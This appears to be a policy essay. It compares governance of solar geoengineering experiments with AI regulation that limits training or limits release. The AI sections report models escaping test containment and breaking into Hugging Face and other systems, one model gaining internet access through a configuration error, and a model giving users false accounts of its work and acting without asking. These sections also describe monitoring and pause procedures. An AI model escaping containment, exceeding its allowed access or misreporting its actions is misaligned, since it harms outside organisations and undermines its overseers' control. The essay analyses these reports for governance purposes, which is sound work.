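If a moratorium exempts research, someone has to decide which projects qualify. No country has set up a regulator for this, so researchers and funders have written their own rules, drawing mostly on three sets of voluntary principles. A group of British academics drew up the Oxford Principles in 2009 and sent them to a House of Commons committee. The US National Academies' 2021 report added practical tools such as permits and a public register of projects. In October 2024 the American Geophysical Union, a society of earth and space scientists, published an ethical framework.

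Erbach summarises the five Oxford Principles: regulate geoengineering as a public good, let the public take part in decisions, publish research openly, have its effects assessed independently, and set up governance before any deployment. The Geophysical Union's principles are similar but add climate justice. Brent and colleagues (2024), whose review the Royal Society summarises, found that the various sets of principles broadly agree. Researchers have had much more trouble applying them.

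### From proposal to published results

Reviewers begin by classifying a proposal, because that decides how much scrutiny it needs. They can use size classes based on mass or forcing, but they should also ask whether the experiment is necessary. The National Academies would consider a deliberate release only if it could supply critical observations that models, laboratories and natural events such as eruptions cannot. ARIA, a British agency, applies a similar test to its own projects, according to its *Exploring Climate Cooling*. The test would rule out even a small launch if it were meant mainly for publicity.

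Someone other than the researchers should then assess the environmental effects. For a few kilograms of material, the assessor would mostly compare the release with what ships, aircraft and sea spray already put into the air. The equipment may well be more dangerous than the material, since a balloon can fall on someone. Most sets of principles also recommend insurance or another way to pay for harm. Insurance for a small test should be cheap, and a high quote would be a sign that the insurer doubted the assessment.

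Consultation has to happen while the team can still change the plan or drop it. All the principles that Brent and colleagues reviewed call for public engagement, but there is no agreement on who should take part or how much is enough. Indigenous peoples have a claim to more than a chance to comment, because under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states should seek their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their land.

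The funder turns the team's promises into conditions of the grant. It can pay in stages, with a fresh decision, called a stage gate, before each one. It can also agree an exit ramp, a rule for ending the project, which works best if it names something observable, such as a measurement outside the predicted range, a community withdrawing consent, or an undisclosed financial interest. Erbach mentions a proposal to move through outdoor tests in stages, as researchers do with new medicines. The comparison is helpful for stopping rules, because a monitoring committee can end a drug trial early. But people downwind of an experiment, unlike patients in a trial, can't refuse to take part, and medicines regulators have legal powers that nobody has over solar geoengineering.

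Independent overseers give their verdict late in the process, but the funder should appoint them before the process begins so that they can check the earlier steps. Their value depends on who appoints them, whether they can refuse a project or only advise, and whether they may disagree in public.

The team should then publish all its results, including failures, and name its funders. In 2022 a project called SATAN released 400 grams of sulphur dioxide from a balloon launched in south-east England. The Royal Society found no peer-reviewed results from it, so other scientists have had little chance to learn from the release or check what happened.

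### SPICE

The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project was an early trial of this kind of procedure. British research councils funded it from 2010. Most of the work was modelling and laboratory research, but the engineers also planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump about 150 litres of water up its tether. They wanted to see how a balloon and hose behaved in the wind, as a step towards a system about 20 kilometres high that could deliver particles to the stratosphere.

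The research councils appointed an outside panel to run a stage gate with five criteria. The team had to show that it had managed the risks, obeyed the regulations, explained the project's purpose clearly, thought through its future uses, and found out what the public and interested groups thought. In June 2011 the panel was satisfied about risks and regulations but asked for more work on the other three. The funders then postponed the flight, while ETC Group and other campaigners demanded that they cancel it.

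The SPICE team called off the flight in May 2012 but continued the indoor work. Two people connected with the project had applied for a patent on a similar delivery system, and the Royal Society reports that this undisclosed conflict of interest was a key factor in the cancellation. Matthew Watson, who led the project, also thought it premature to go ahead without rules for such experiments.

The panel identified weaknesses before anyone launched a balloon, as a stage gate is meant to ensure. But none of its five criteria dealt directly with financial interests, so the most damaging problem came to light in another way.

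### SCoPEx and the cancelled Swedish flight

Harvard's SCoPEx project ran from 2015 to 2024. The team planned to send a balloon with propellers up to about 20 kilometres, release up to about two kilograms of calcium carbonate, and fly back through the plume to measure how the particles spread and reacted. The team first wanted to test the balloon and its instruments without releasing anything. The Swedish Space Corporation was to launch that flight from its base near Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, in June 2021.

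Harvard had appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami people in the Nordic countries and Russia, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for the flight to be cancelled. They objected to the technology itself and complained that nobody had consulted them. At the end of March the committee recommended suspending the flight until the team had talked to people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled it. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without having released any particles.

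The Royal Society points out that SCoPEx did plan to engage the public, and concludes that engagement cannot guarantee acceptance. Better-timed engagement would have answered the complaint about consultation, but probably not the objection to stratospheric injection, because no change to the balloon flight could have met that objection. Harvard's committee could judge the flight, but nobody had given it authority to decide whether the world should develop the technology.

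### The spray test at Alameda

The University of Washington's test at Alameda, on San Francisco Bay, did begin. In April 2024 researchers started spraying fine sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum. They wanted to find out whether their machine could produce particles of the right size for marine cloud brightening and how the particles changed as they drifted along the deck. They did not try to brighten any clouds.

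City officials said they had learned of the work from news reports. In May they ordered the team to stop, saying the spraying broke the museum's lease. The city then hired consultants, who found no measurable health risk to people nearby, but the council voted unanimously in June to refuse permission. The researchers have said they are looking for another site, according to the Royal Society. In 2025 journalists reported that the team had also hoped to run a far larger test over the ocean.

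The consultation came after the experiment had started, so the city had to either approve something it hadn't been asked about or end it. The consultants' findings might have carried more weight if the city had received them before the first spray.

### The British projects

ARIA, the largest public funder of this research, has had these cases to learn from. Parliament set it up in 2023 to pay for high-risk research. Carbon Brief's *How the UK is and is not studying solar geoengineering* says ARIA announced its spending on the projects publicly because it wanted to be transparent. Five of its 22 research teams plan outdoor experiments.

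| Project | What the team would do | Place | Latest known state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sea-ice thickening | Pump seawater onto winter ice, over 0.1 square kilometres at first and up to 1 later | Nunavut, Canada | Began in January 2026 |
| Cloud brightening over the reef | Spray seawater | Great Barrier Reef, Australia | Continues earlier Australian work, with more tests planned |
| Cloud brightening in Britain | Spray seawater in bursts of 5 to 10 minutes | No site chosen | Not before 2028, and only with further funding |
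| Charged fog | Use drones to charge fog over an area about the size of a football field | Britain, no site chosen | Equipment tests from winter 2026, experiment in winter 2027 if approved |
| Mineral dusts | Carry milligrams of limestone and other dusts to the stratosphere in a container and bring them back | Britain or abroad | Choosing a site |

In *Exploring Climate Cooling*, Symes (2026) confirms that the last three were still looking for sites in April. ARIA has reported no outdoor experiments in Britain so far.

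ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* limits how long an experiment's effects may last as well as its size. The effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and no team may release toxic material. The 24-hour limit favours work in the lower atmosphere, where spray soon falls out. SCoPEx's two kilograms of calcium carbonate would probably have exceeded it, unless ARIA counted a plume as gone once nobody could detect it. That may be why the dusts in ARIA's own stratospheric experiment stay in a container. Thickened ice is meant to last well beyond a day, so ARIA presumably accepts it as reversible because it eventually melts.

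Each team must find a site, hold meetings there, and let local people help design the experiment. Independent experts assess the environmental and legal issues and publish their findings. An Oversight Committee of international experts then reviews the plan, and ARIA's chief executive, who is accountable to Parliament, decides. He must publish the committee's advice and explain why if he departs from it, and committee members may criticise him in public. ARIA can put an experiment on hold if local support is too weak.

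Teams funded by ARIA sign a pledge to publish all their experimental data and to license any patents free of charge for research. This deals with part of what went wrong at SPICE. The teams may still apply for patents, so the pledge does not replace a duty to declare them.

People near a site can therefore influence an experiment there, but the programme as a whole has no similar process. A ministerial answer republished on Parallel Parliament, a website of British parliamentary records, confirms that ARIA does not intend to hold a public consultation on the programme.

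The Arctic project was the first to be approved under this system. Its partners, Real Ice and Arctic Reflections, wanted to work near two Inuit communities, Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq. In its letter of 9 December 2025, the Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval if ARIA confirmed that the project obeyed the law, including Indigenous rights, and the teams kept working with local people.

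The committee also wanted ARIA to seek consent from two larger bodies, the Inuit Circumpolar Council and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, which represents Inuit across Canada. It accepted that the experiments were small, but argued that the partners' ambitions, such as Real Ice's mission to "prove and scale" ways of preserving sea ice, implied effects across borders. It suggested that ARIA consider postponing if the two bodies had not consented by the start date.

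ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the funding nine days later, in a reply published as ARIA (2025). He was satisfied that the two communities had consented. He told his staff to use their "very best efforts" to consult the larger bodies before work started and to build consent with them over time, but he did not make their consent a condition. Gur also ordered an independent check that the project complied with the law and Indigenous rights. The experiments began in January.

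ARIA's published procedure now puts the independent legal assessment before the committee's review. For the Arctic project, the assessment came after the approval and only weeks before the start, when it would have been awkward to act on a bad result. The committee does not check legal compliance, and it relied on documents the teams supplied. Outsiders can identify these weaknesses because ARIA published both letters.

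### Why projects stopped

| Test | Material released or planned | Who reviewed it | Why it stopped | Physical danger found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPICE balloon, 2011 | About 150 litres of water | A panel for the research councils | An undisclosed patent interest, campaigners' opposition and the lack of rules | None |
| SCoPEx test flight, 2021 | None | Harvard's advisory committee | Saami and environmental groups objected, and the Swedish host withdrew | None |
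| Alameda spray, 2024 | Fine sea salt | The city, after the test had begun | The city had no notice and refused permission | None |
| ARIA's Arctic ice, 2026 | Seawater | ARIA's committee and chief executive | It went ahead | None reported |

People objected to these projects over private interests, late notice, a lack of consent, and where the work was heading. Nobody stopped a project because they had found it to be physically dangerous. The SPICE panel was satisfied with the safety plans, the Swedish flight would have released nothing, and Alameda's consultants found no measurable risk. SAPEA notes that even small engineering tests have been controversial.

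Three cancelled projects are a small sample, and none was large enough to do much harm. Bigger experiments might well be unsafe, so physical limits are still necessary. These limits also protect people who cannot object to an experiment because they never hear about it.

But a rule based only on physical size would have let all four projects proceed. It would have exempted the Swedish flight entirely, because with no release there was no mass or forcing to measure. The disputes would have remained, because the rule would not have required anyone to declare a patent, warn a city or ask the Saami. Exempting small experiments based only on mass would therefore free scientists from regulation but would not prevent the opposition that has ended their projects.

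A drafter can deal with this by giving the law two triggers. A release above a set size would need a full environmental permit. Any outdoor test meant to advance solar geoengineering, even one that released nothing, would have to be listed in a public register with its funders, patents and planned follow-up. The researchers would also need agreement from whoever controls the site. Registering a test like the Swedish one could take a few pages. Researchers could be tempted to relabel their work to avoid the second trigger, as with any rule based on purpose. The Oversight Committee's approach to the Arctic partners has a similar drawback, because a team that expects its ambitions to bring extra consultation may remove them from its website.

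Consultation could also become a veto for anyone who dislikes the technology. If every town can refuse, and campaigners can go from town to town, a country could permit research in law and still have none outdoors. Opponents would welcome that result, but a government that has chosen to allow research should not leave the decision to whichever council comes next. It would be better for a national parliament to decide whether the programme should exist and for local people to decide whether to host a test. Under that arrangement, Alameda's council could still have refused the use of its waterfront, but its vote would not have substituted for a national decision on cloud brightening.

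### What the law requires, and the 2026 briefings

No binding international agreement specifically covers solar geoengineering research or deployment. The 1977 convention on environmental modification prohibits only military or other hostile uses. Erbach notes that the treaty on long-range air pollution covers sulphur dioxide near the ground but not in the stratosphere, and that the climate convention's members have never put solar geoengineering on their formal agenda. The 2010 biodiversity decision is not binding.

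General national law applies to some experiments. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology says researchers in Britain might need a permit under environmental rules such as the Environmental Permitting Regulations of 2016, which cover England and Wales. In the United States, the federal reporting rule for weather modification and the state bans apply to outdoor releases. The Arctic teams were subject to Nunavut's licensing and environmental screening, and the Oversight Committee's list of documents includes a research licence and a screening decision. These rules are binding, but they were written for pollution, cloud seeding or fieldwork, and officials applying them need not consider where an experiment might lead.

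ARIA's conditions are also binding, but only on teams it funds. Stardust, a private company, published its own guiding principles in April 2026, but no outside body can enforce them. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated Make Sunsets' releases at only about a tenth of a tonne of sulphur dioxide, and that the agency said it was examining what authority it had to respond if they grew.

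The 2026 briefings for the two parliaments describe the choices without recommending one. Erbach, writing for the European Parliament in May, separates rules that enable research, such as a funded programme with regular assessments, from rules that restrict it, such as strict conditions on each experiment. He reads the precautionary principle as allowing outdoor experiments only if researchers can prove them safe. The projects described here could probably have met that standard, so applying it would not have prevented the disputes about consent and money. Erbach also observes that, in practice, local people have acted as gatekeepers.

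The British briefing, published in July, focuses more on institutions. Its contributors worried about the lack of a binding international framework but disagreed about the cause. Some blamed the fear that discussing the technology would weaken emissions cuts, while others blamed the absence of any international body able to enforce rules. Some also thought effective governance would need impact assessments, capable institutions, broad participation and adaptable rules, as well as a regulator.

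The new initiatives are mostly voluntary. The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform will offer researchers practical tools but cannot compel them to use any. Erbach dates the platform to 2026, and the British briefing still described it as forthcoming in July. The EU is funding research, through a €35 million tender, on how to detect an intervention and trace who carried it out. The Royal Society suggests that governments begin by making a particular department responsible for the subject.

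Britain could go further without waiting for a treaty. Its permitting regulators already have inspectors and penalties, and ministers could ask Parliament to bring every outdoor solar geoengineering test under them, with the light registration described above for tests that release nothing. ARIA's teams would have little extra to do, since they already produce most of the documents. The main change would be for people outside the programme, because the next privately funded balloon of sulphur dioxide would need an approval that was not required in 2022.

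## Artificial intelligence: limiting training or limiting release

Governments have much the same choice to make about artificial intelligence (AI). They can limit the training of powerful models, or allow training and limit only release. Limiting only release would still allow some deployment, because a developer can use a model for months inside its own company, on real work and sometimes with access to the internet, before releasing it.

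### From training to published weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mainly of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. The main training run adjusts these weights until the model predicts text well, which produces a base model. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's attempts at a task and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Regulators measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The largest recent runs used more than 10²⁶.

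Developers test a model during and after training. Their employees may then use it for programming and research. In a limited release, selected customers or outside testers get access. In a general release, anyone can use the model through a website or a paid API, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Some developers also publish the weights, so people can download the model and run it themselves.

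| Stage | What a limit here would stop | What it would leave legal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The creation of the model | Work with existing models |
| Testing | Trials that could go wrong, such as hacking exercises | Training, though the developer would know less about the result |
| Internal use | The developer's own use of the model for programming and research | Training and testing |
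| Limited release | Access for selected outsiders | All work inside the company |
| General release | Public access, and misuse by strangers | Work inside the company and access for selected customers |
| Publication of weights | Copies that nobody can withdraw | Access through the developer's own computers |

A limit on testing makes sense as a condition on how to test, for example that the computers must have no route to the internet. It looks odd because safety rules usually require more testing.

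Publishing a model's weights is the stage that a developer cannot undo. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this reason in July 2025 for postponing a model whose weights the company planned to publish, as Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reports. OpenAI published the weights of two models that August, so the extra caution delayed it by a few weeks. A developer that keeps the weights private can watch how people use the model, tighten its restrictions or switch it off. A drafter who is unsure how dangerous a model is can therefore justify a limit on publishing weights more easily than any other limit, though it would not affect companies that keep their weights private.

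### Why release can be too late

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had reduced the models' usual tendency to refuse such tasks. The models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were narrowly focused on solving the test and that Hugging Face might have held the solutions.

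Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs in which a model takes a series of actions without a person directing each one, took part in the break-in. The Australian government and the United Nations later found that the agents had used similar but less extensive methods on government and UN websites, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and question a public chatbot. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic said that its model Claude had hacked three companies, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

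A rule on release would not have applied to the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in, and it would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol only when customers used it. A limit on training could have prevented the break-in only if it had been strict enough to rule out both models. Better isolation would have been a less drastic remedy. The case is good evidence that a test can harm outsiders when containment fails. It is poor evidence of how a model behaves during ordinary office work, because OpenAI had set the models a hacking task and weakened their refusals.

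Internal use has also caused problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods, which also gave it more opportunities to do things its users did not want. When a limited number of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access and built new tests based on those failures. Supporters of a release-only rule can fairly say that internal use worked as a safeguard, since employees found the faults before customers did. But the episode also shows that a developer can wrongly judge a model fit for internal use.

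Developers also use unreleased models to do AI research, including work on the next model. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which reports that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories fear that progress could then move faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. A rule that barred only release could increase that risk. A developer with a model it was not allowed to sell would still have reason to use it for research, and would have more computers available to do so because none would be serving the model to customers.

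### The case for limiting only release

Release is easier to monitor than training because it is public. Training happens in data centres, on chips that may also run existing models for customers. Outsiders can see the buildings, estimate their electricity use and perhaps trace chip orders, but they cannot tell from this whether the chips are training a new model. To enforce a limit on training, a government would need inspectors, access to companies' records or employees willing to report violations.

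Safety researchers also need models to study. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports efforts to hold back AI capabilities, but rejects the view that people worried about AI should largely give up technical safety work and campaign for restraint instead. It particularly favors work on making AI systems that do safety research safe. Under a limit on training, much technical safety work could continue on existing models, but researchers could not study failures that appear only in more capable models until somebody trained one.

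A drafter might exempt training for safety research, but would face the same difficulty as with the word "development" in the non-use agreement. Training a model to check its own work, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. A company can sort its own work more easily. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the company tightened its security in August 2026, it moved safety work into the new environments first and left a significant number of other jobs paused. Officials enforcing an exemption would have had to trust the company's own account of which jobs were safety work.

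Release also exposes a model to many more people, some of whom want to do harm. While the model is under development, the company controls who uses it and can monitor almost everything it does. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm in another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. The company estimates the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can impose this kind of monitoring on people who run it at home.

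Mistakes are also easier to correct at the release stage. A regulator that wrongly blocks the release of a finished model can reverse the decision the next day, but wrongly blocking a training run delays the model, and whatever scientists would have learned from it, by months.

These are good reasons to regulate release, but weaker reasons to leave the earlier stages unregulated. A developer that had built an expensive model would press hard for permission to sell it, as the solar geoengineering company Stardust would under a deployment-only moratorium. If the main fear is that a model will escape control, rather than be misused by customers, the danger begins before release.

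### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A company that uses its own system in the EU for its intended purpose may have put it into service. A developer in San Francisco that uses an unreleased model only there seems to be outside the Act.

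The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models nevertheless depend on training. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with the main training run, so a company planning to sell in Europe cannot leave its safety work until the launch.

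None of this caps the amount of training, but the Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Such an order would be effective while the model ran only on the developer's own computers, and almost useless once people had downloaded the weights.

California's legislators first tried something stricter. Their bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down fully before they started training it. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, the bill would also have barred developers from releasing it or using it themselves for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Few rules limit developers' own use of their models, so that clause is worth drafters' attention. However, because it exempted evaluation,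 it would not have covered a hacking test like the one in July 2026.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later adjustments, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months, and publish a report when they release a new model. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, but officials cannot order a developer to stop training or to withhold a model.

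Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's systems but injured nobody, the incident might therefore go unreported. Listing unauthorised access to outside systems as a separate type of incident would cover such cases.

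New York similarly softened its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with legislators. The final text, amended in 2026, drops the prohibition and largely follows California's law. It allows only 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

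| Text | Training | Internal use | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (2024) | No cap; notice to the Commission above 10²⁵ operations | Largely exempt unless the developer puts a system into service in the EU | Safety duties; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Allowed if the developer could shut the model down | Barred if the risk was unreasonable | Barred if the risk was unreasonable |
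| California SB 53 (2025) | No cap | Allowed, with risk summaries to the state | Allowed, with a published report |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended 2026) | No cap | Allowed, under a published safety plan | Allowed, with a published report |

Legislators in both states considered prohibiting dangerous releases but settled for requiring disclosure. Even a limit on AI releases alone, supposedly the modest option, has been hard to pass into law.

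### Calls to pause, and pauses that happened

Proposals to slow AI down usually concern training. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people who fear a catastrophe should consider trying to stop anyone from building the dangerous systems, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are. In a better-known open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

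More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major developer paused in response. The letter did not define "more powerful", which is hard to judge before a model exists. It would have left GPT-4 on sale and allowed research on existing systems, though critics sometimes assumed it was broader. In October 2025 the institute organised a broader statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The prohibition would not end until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely, and strong public support. Like the non-use agreement, the statement would stop development, but the agreement has no condition for lifting its restrictions.

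The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made a smaller request, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people could sign. Someone can support building these tools without believing that it is time to use them, or agreeing about the danger.

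The signatories disagree about a good deal in their comments. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not be excessive, according to The Decoder. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely hard and might do more harm than good, but prefers a planned approach to a panic. John Schulman, the chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wants the companies to begin designing the mechanisms themselves. The equivalent in solar geoengineering would be to ask for a treaty body with satellites and a procedure for imposing a moratorium, but not for the moratorium itself. SRM360's *SRM bans and moratoria* gives learning more about the risks as one purpose of a moratorium, which matches the signatories' idea of buying time.

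OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the centre of the dispute, welcomed the statement. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work and that Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement. Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to "harden" against the new capabilities.

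In 2026 OpenAI paused its own work at several stages of development. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each job before letting it resume. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* explains that the company is applying safeguards earlier in training and across more internal testing, as well as when it prepares models for release.

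The September escape led to a broader pause in the training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded in several ways and found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI says it repaired. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced the restart publicly on 23 October, three weeks later.

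Nobody outside OpenAI decided when these pauses should end. The research groups METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups said they had not verified the fixes. A pause by one developer also does not bind its competitors. The PYMNTS article *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August pause with Meta's approach.

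OpenAI also limited release without stopping training. At the end of September it dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing The New York Times, says the reason was that the model had not met safety standards. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, the current model, and could handle complex jobs unaided. But it sometimes gave users a false account of what it had done, carried on with a task without asking, or used outside tools when that could be risky. OpenAI says the decision was separate from the training pause.

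The company hopes to reuse the base model for future GPT-6 models. This is sensible if the faults came from later training, because the base model is expensive to make and may be sound. But cancelling a release then does not get rid of the model. If a regulator blocked a model for deceiving people, the developer could train the same base a little more and release it under another name. An order against release should therefore cover every model trained from the same base until the developer shows that it has removed the fault.

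### How a limit on computation ages

Most proposals to limit training rely on a count of operations, because a developer knows the number before the run starts. The weakness of the count is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount required halves about every eight months, which is nearly threefold a year. If efficiency improves exactly threefold a year, a model that takes *C* operations today will take

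*C* / 3ᵗ

after *t* years. For 10²⁶ operations and two years, that is 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The next table continues the calculation. It assumes that each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half the peak speed of a common AI chip from 2022, and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | Chips needed for a 116-day run | Electricity |
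| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 20,000 | 28 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,200 | 3 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 250 | 0.35 megawatts |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 27 | 0.04 megawatts |

In practice, the number of chips needed would fall faster, because chips improve too. If the trend lasted, a well-funded university department could be able to train a model in four years that only a few companies can afford to train now, but nobody knows whether it will last. Epoch's range for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, so the two-year figure could be as low as 3.6 × 10²⁴ or as high as 3 × 10²⁵.

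Suppose a law banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds every year. After two years, a developer could legally train a model that would take 9 × 10²⁶ operations today. Shortly after that, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. To keep the ban equally strict, legislators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and within a few years inspectors would have to check small computer rooms.

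The same fixed threshold can also become too broad. Developers spend more on training each year, so it covers more companies over time, including some whose models are behind the leaders. It would then burden ordinary developers while still allowing abilities it was meant to prevent. A drafter should therefore decide whether the aim is to watch the leading companies, which may require raising the threshold over time, or to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, which requires lowering it. The EU lets the Commission amend its threshold, and California's law requires officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027.

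A count of training operations also misses other ways to make a model more capable. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, or let a model compute for longer before it replies.

A limit on aerosol mass does not go out of date like this. A tonne of sulphur dioxide released at the same height and place in 2036 will reflect about as much sunlight as one released in 2026, because the physics will not change. Parson and Keith's moratorium threshold, about 100,000 tonnes a year, will therefore allow about the same effect in two years as it does now. If sulphur improved as fast as AI training, 11,000 tonnes would have that effect by then. Someone may find a better particle, and the law would then need a new figure for it, but there is a limit to how much light a gram of material can scatter. A treaty could keep its limit on sulphur dioxide for decades, while a limit on training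 operations needs a review date and an official with the power to change it.

Legislators can regulate what a model can do, using tests that, unlike limits on the number of training operations, do not go out of date as training becomes cheaper. OpenAI took this approach on 7 August 2026, when it decided that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework and added monitoring whenever the model used tools. Because these tests need a model to test, they can be used to control internal use and release but cannot prevent the first training run. A practical rule could use the number of operations to decide who must notify the government and test a model, then use the test results to decide what the developer may do with it.

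### How far the comparison with solar geoengineering goes

Writers have compared the two technologies for more than a decade, often because a few people could use either to change everyone's future. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* warns that geoengineering could let one country alter the global climate alone, and that rapid progress in AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. A columnist in The Independent compared the argument over banning geoengineering research to the one about AI, and remarked that the latter had not stopped AI.

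*The Great Downside Dilemma for Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) develops the comparison furthest. For both stratospheric geoengineering and artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities across a wide range of subjects), people must decide whether to accept a risk of catastrophe for a great benefit. Baum argues that the answer depends partly on how bad life would be without the technology, so governments can make both gambles less tempting by cutting emissions and reducing poverty. He favours research on geoengineering before any decision to inject particles. He treats the decision about each technology as a launch, which suits injection flights. The events of 2026 suggest that AI has no single moment of launch, since its effects can reach outsiders during a test.

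Specialists in solar geoengineering have begun to compare their field with AI. In *When Governance Lags*, Peterson and Nicholson (2026) chose AI, gene editing and carbon removal as cases their field might learn from. They want to use the AI case to study how states seek security and exercise restraint while several disruptive technologies develop at once. They caution that no analogy is perfect and offer theirs as "orientation rather than prediction". People who compare AI with nuclear power and weapons are often cautious too. Most of the work on copying the international nuclear agency covered by *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also stresses the differences between the two fields.

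The comparison is weakest on physical harm at small scale. A kilogram of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere has no detectable effect on the climate, and the harm grows with the amount. In AI the harm depends on what the model can do and what it can reach, so a single test with a capable model can damage a company on the other side of the world. The European Commission's scientific advisers would let small, harmless solar geoengineering experiments proceed. A similar exemption in an AI law would have to define "small" by the model's abilities and the strength of its containment, because the number of people or computers in a test is a poor guide to the danger.

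Training also produces the finished product, which the developer can put to work the day training ends. After decades of modelling stratospheric aerosols, somebody would still have to build a fleet before they could cool the planet, and other governments would probably notice. Barring only deployment would therefore leave years of warning for solar geoengineering but not for AI. This is a reason to intervene earlier in AI, even for someone who thinks the two equally dangerous.

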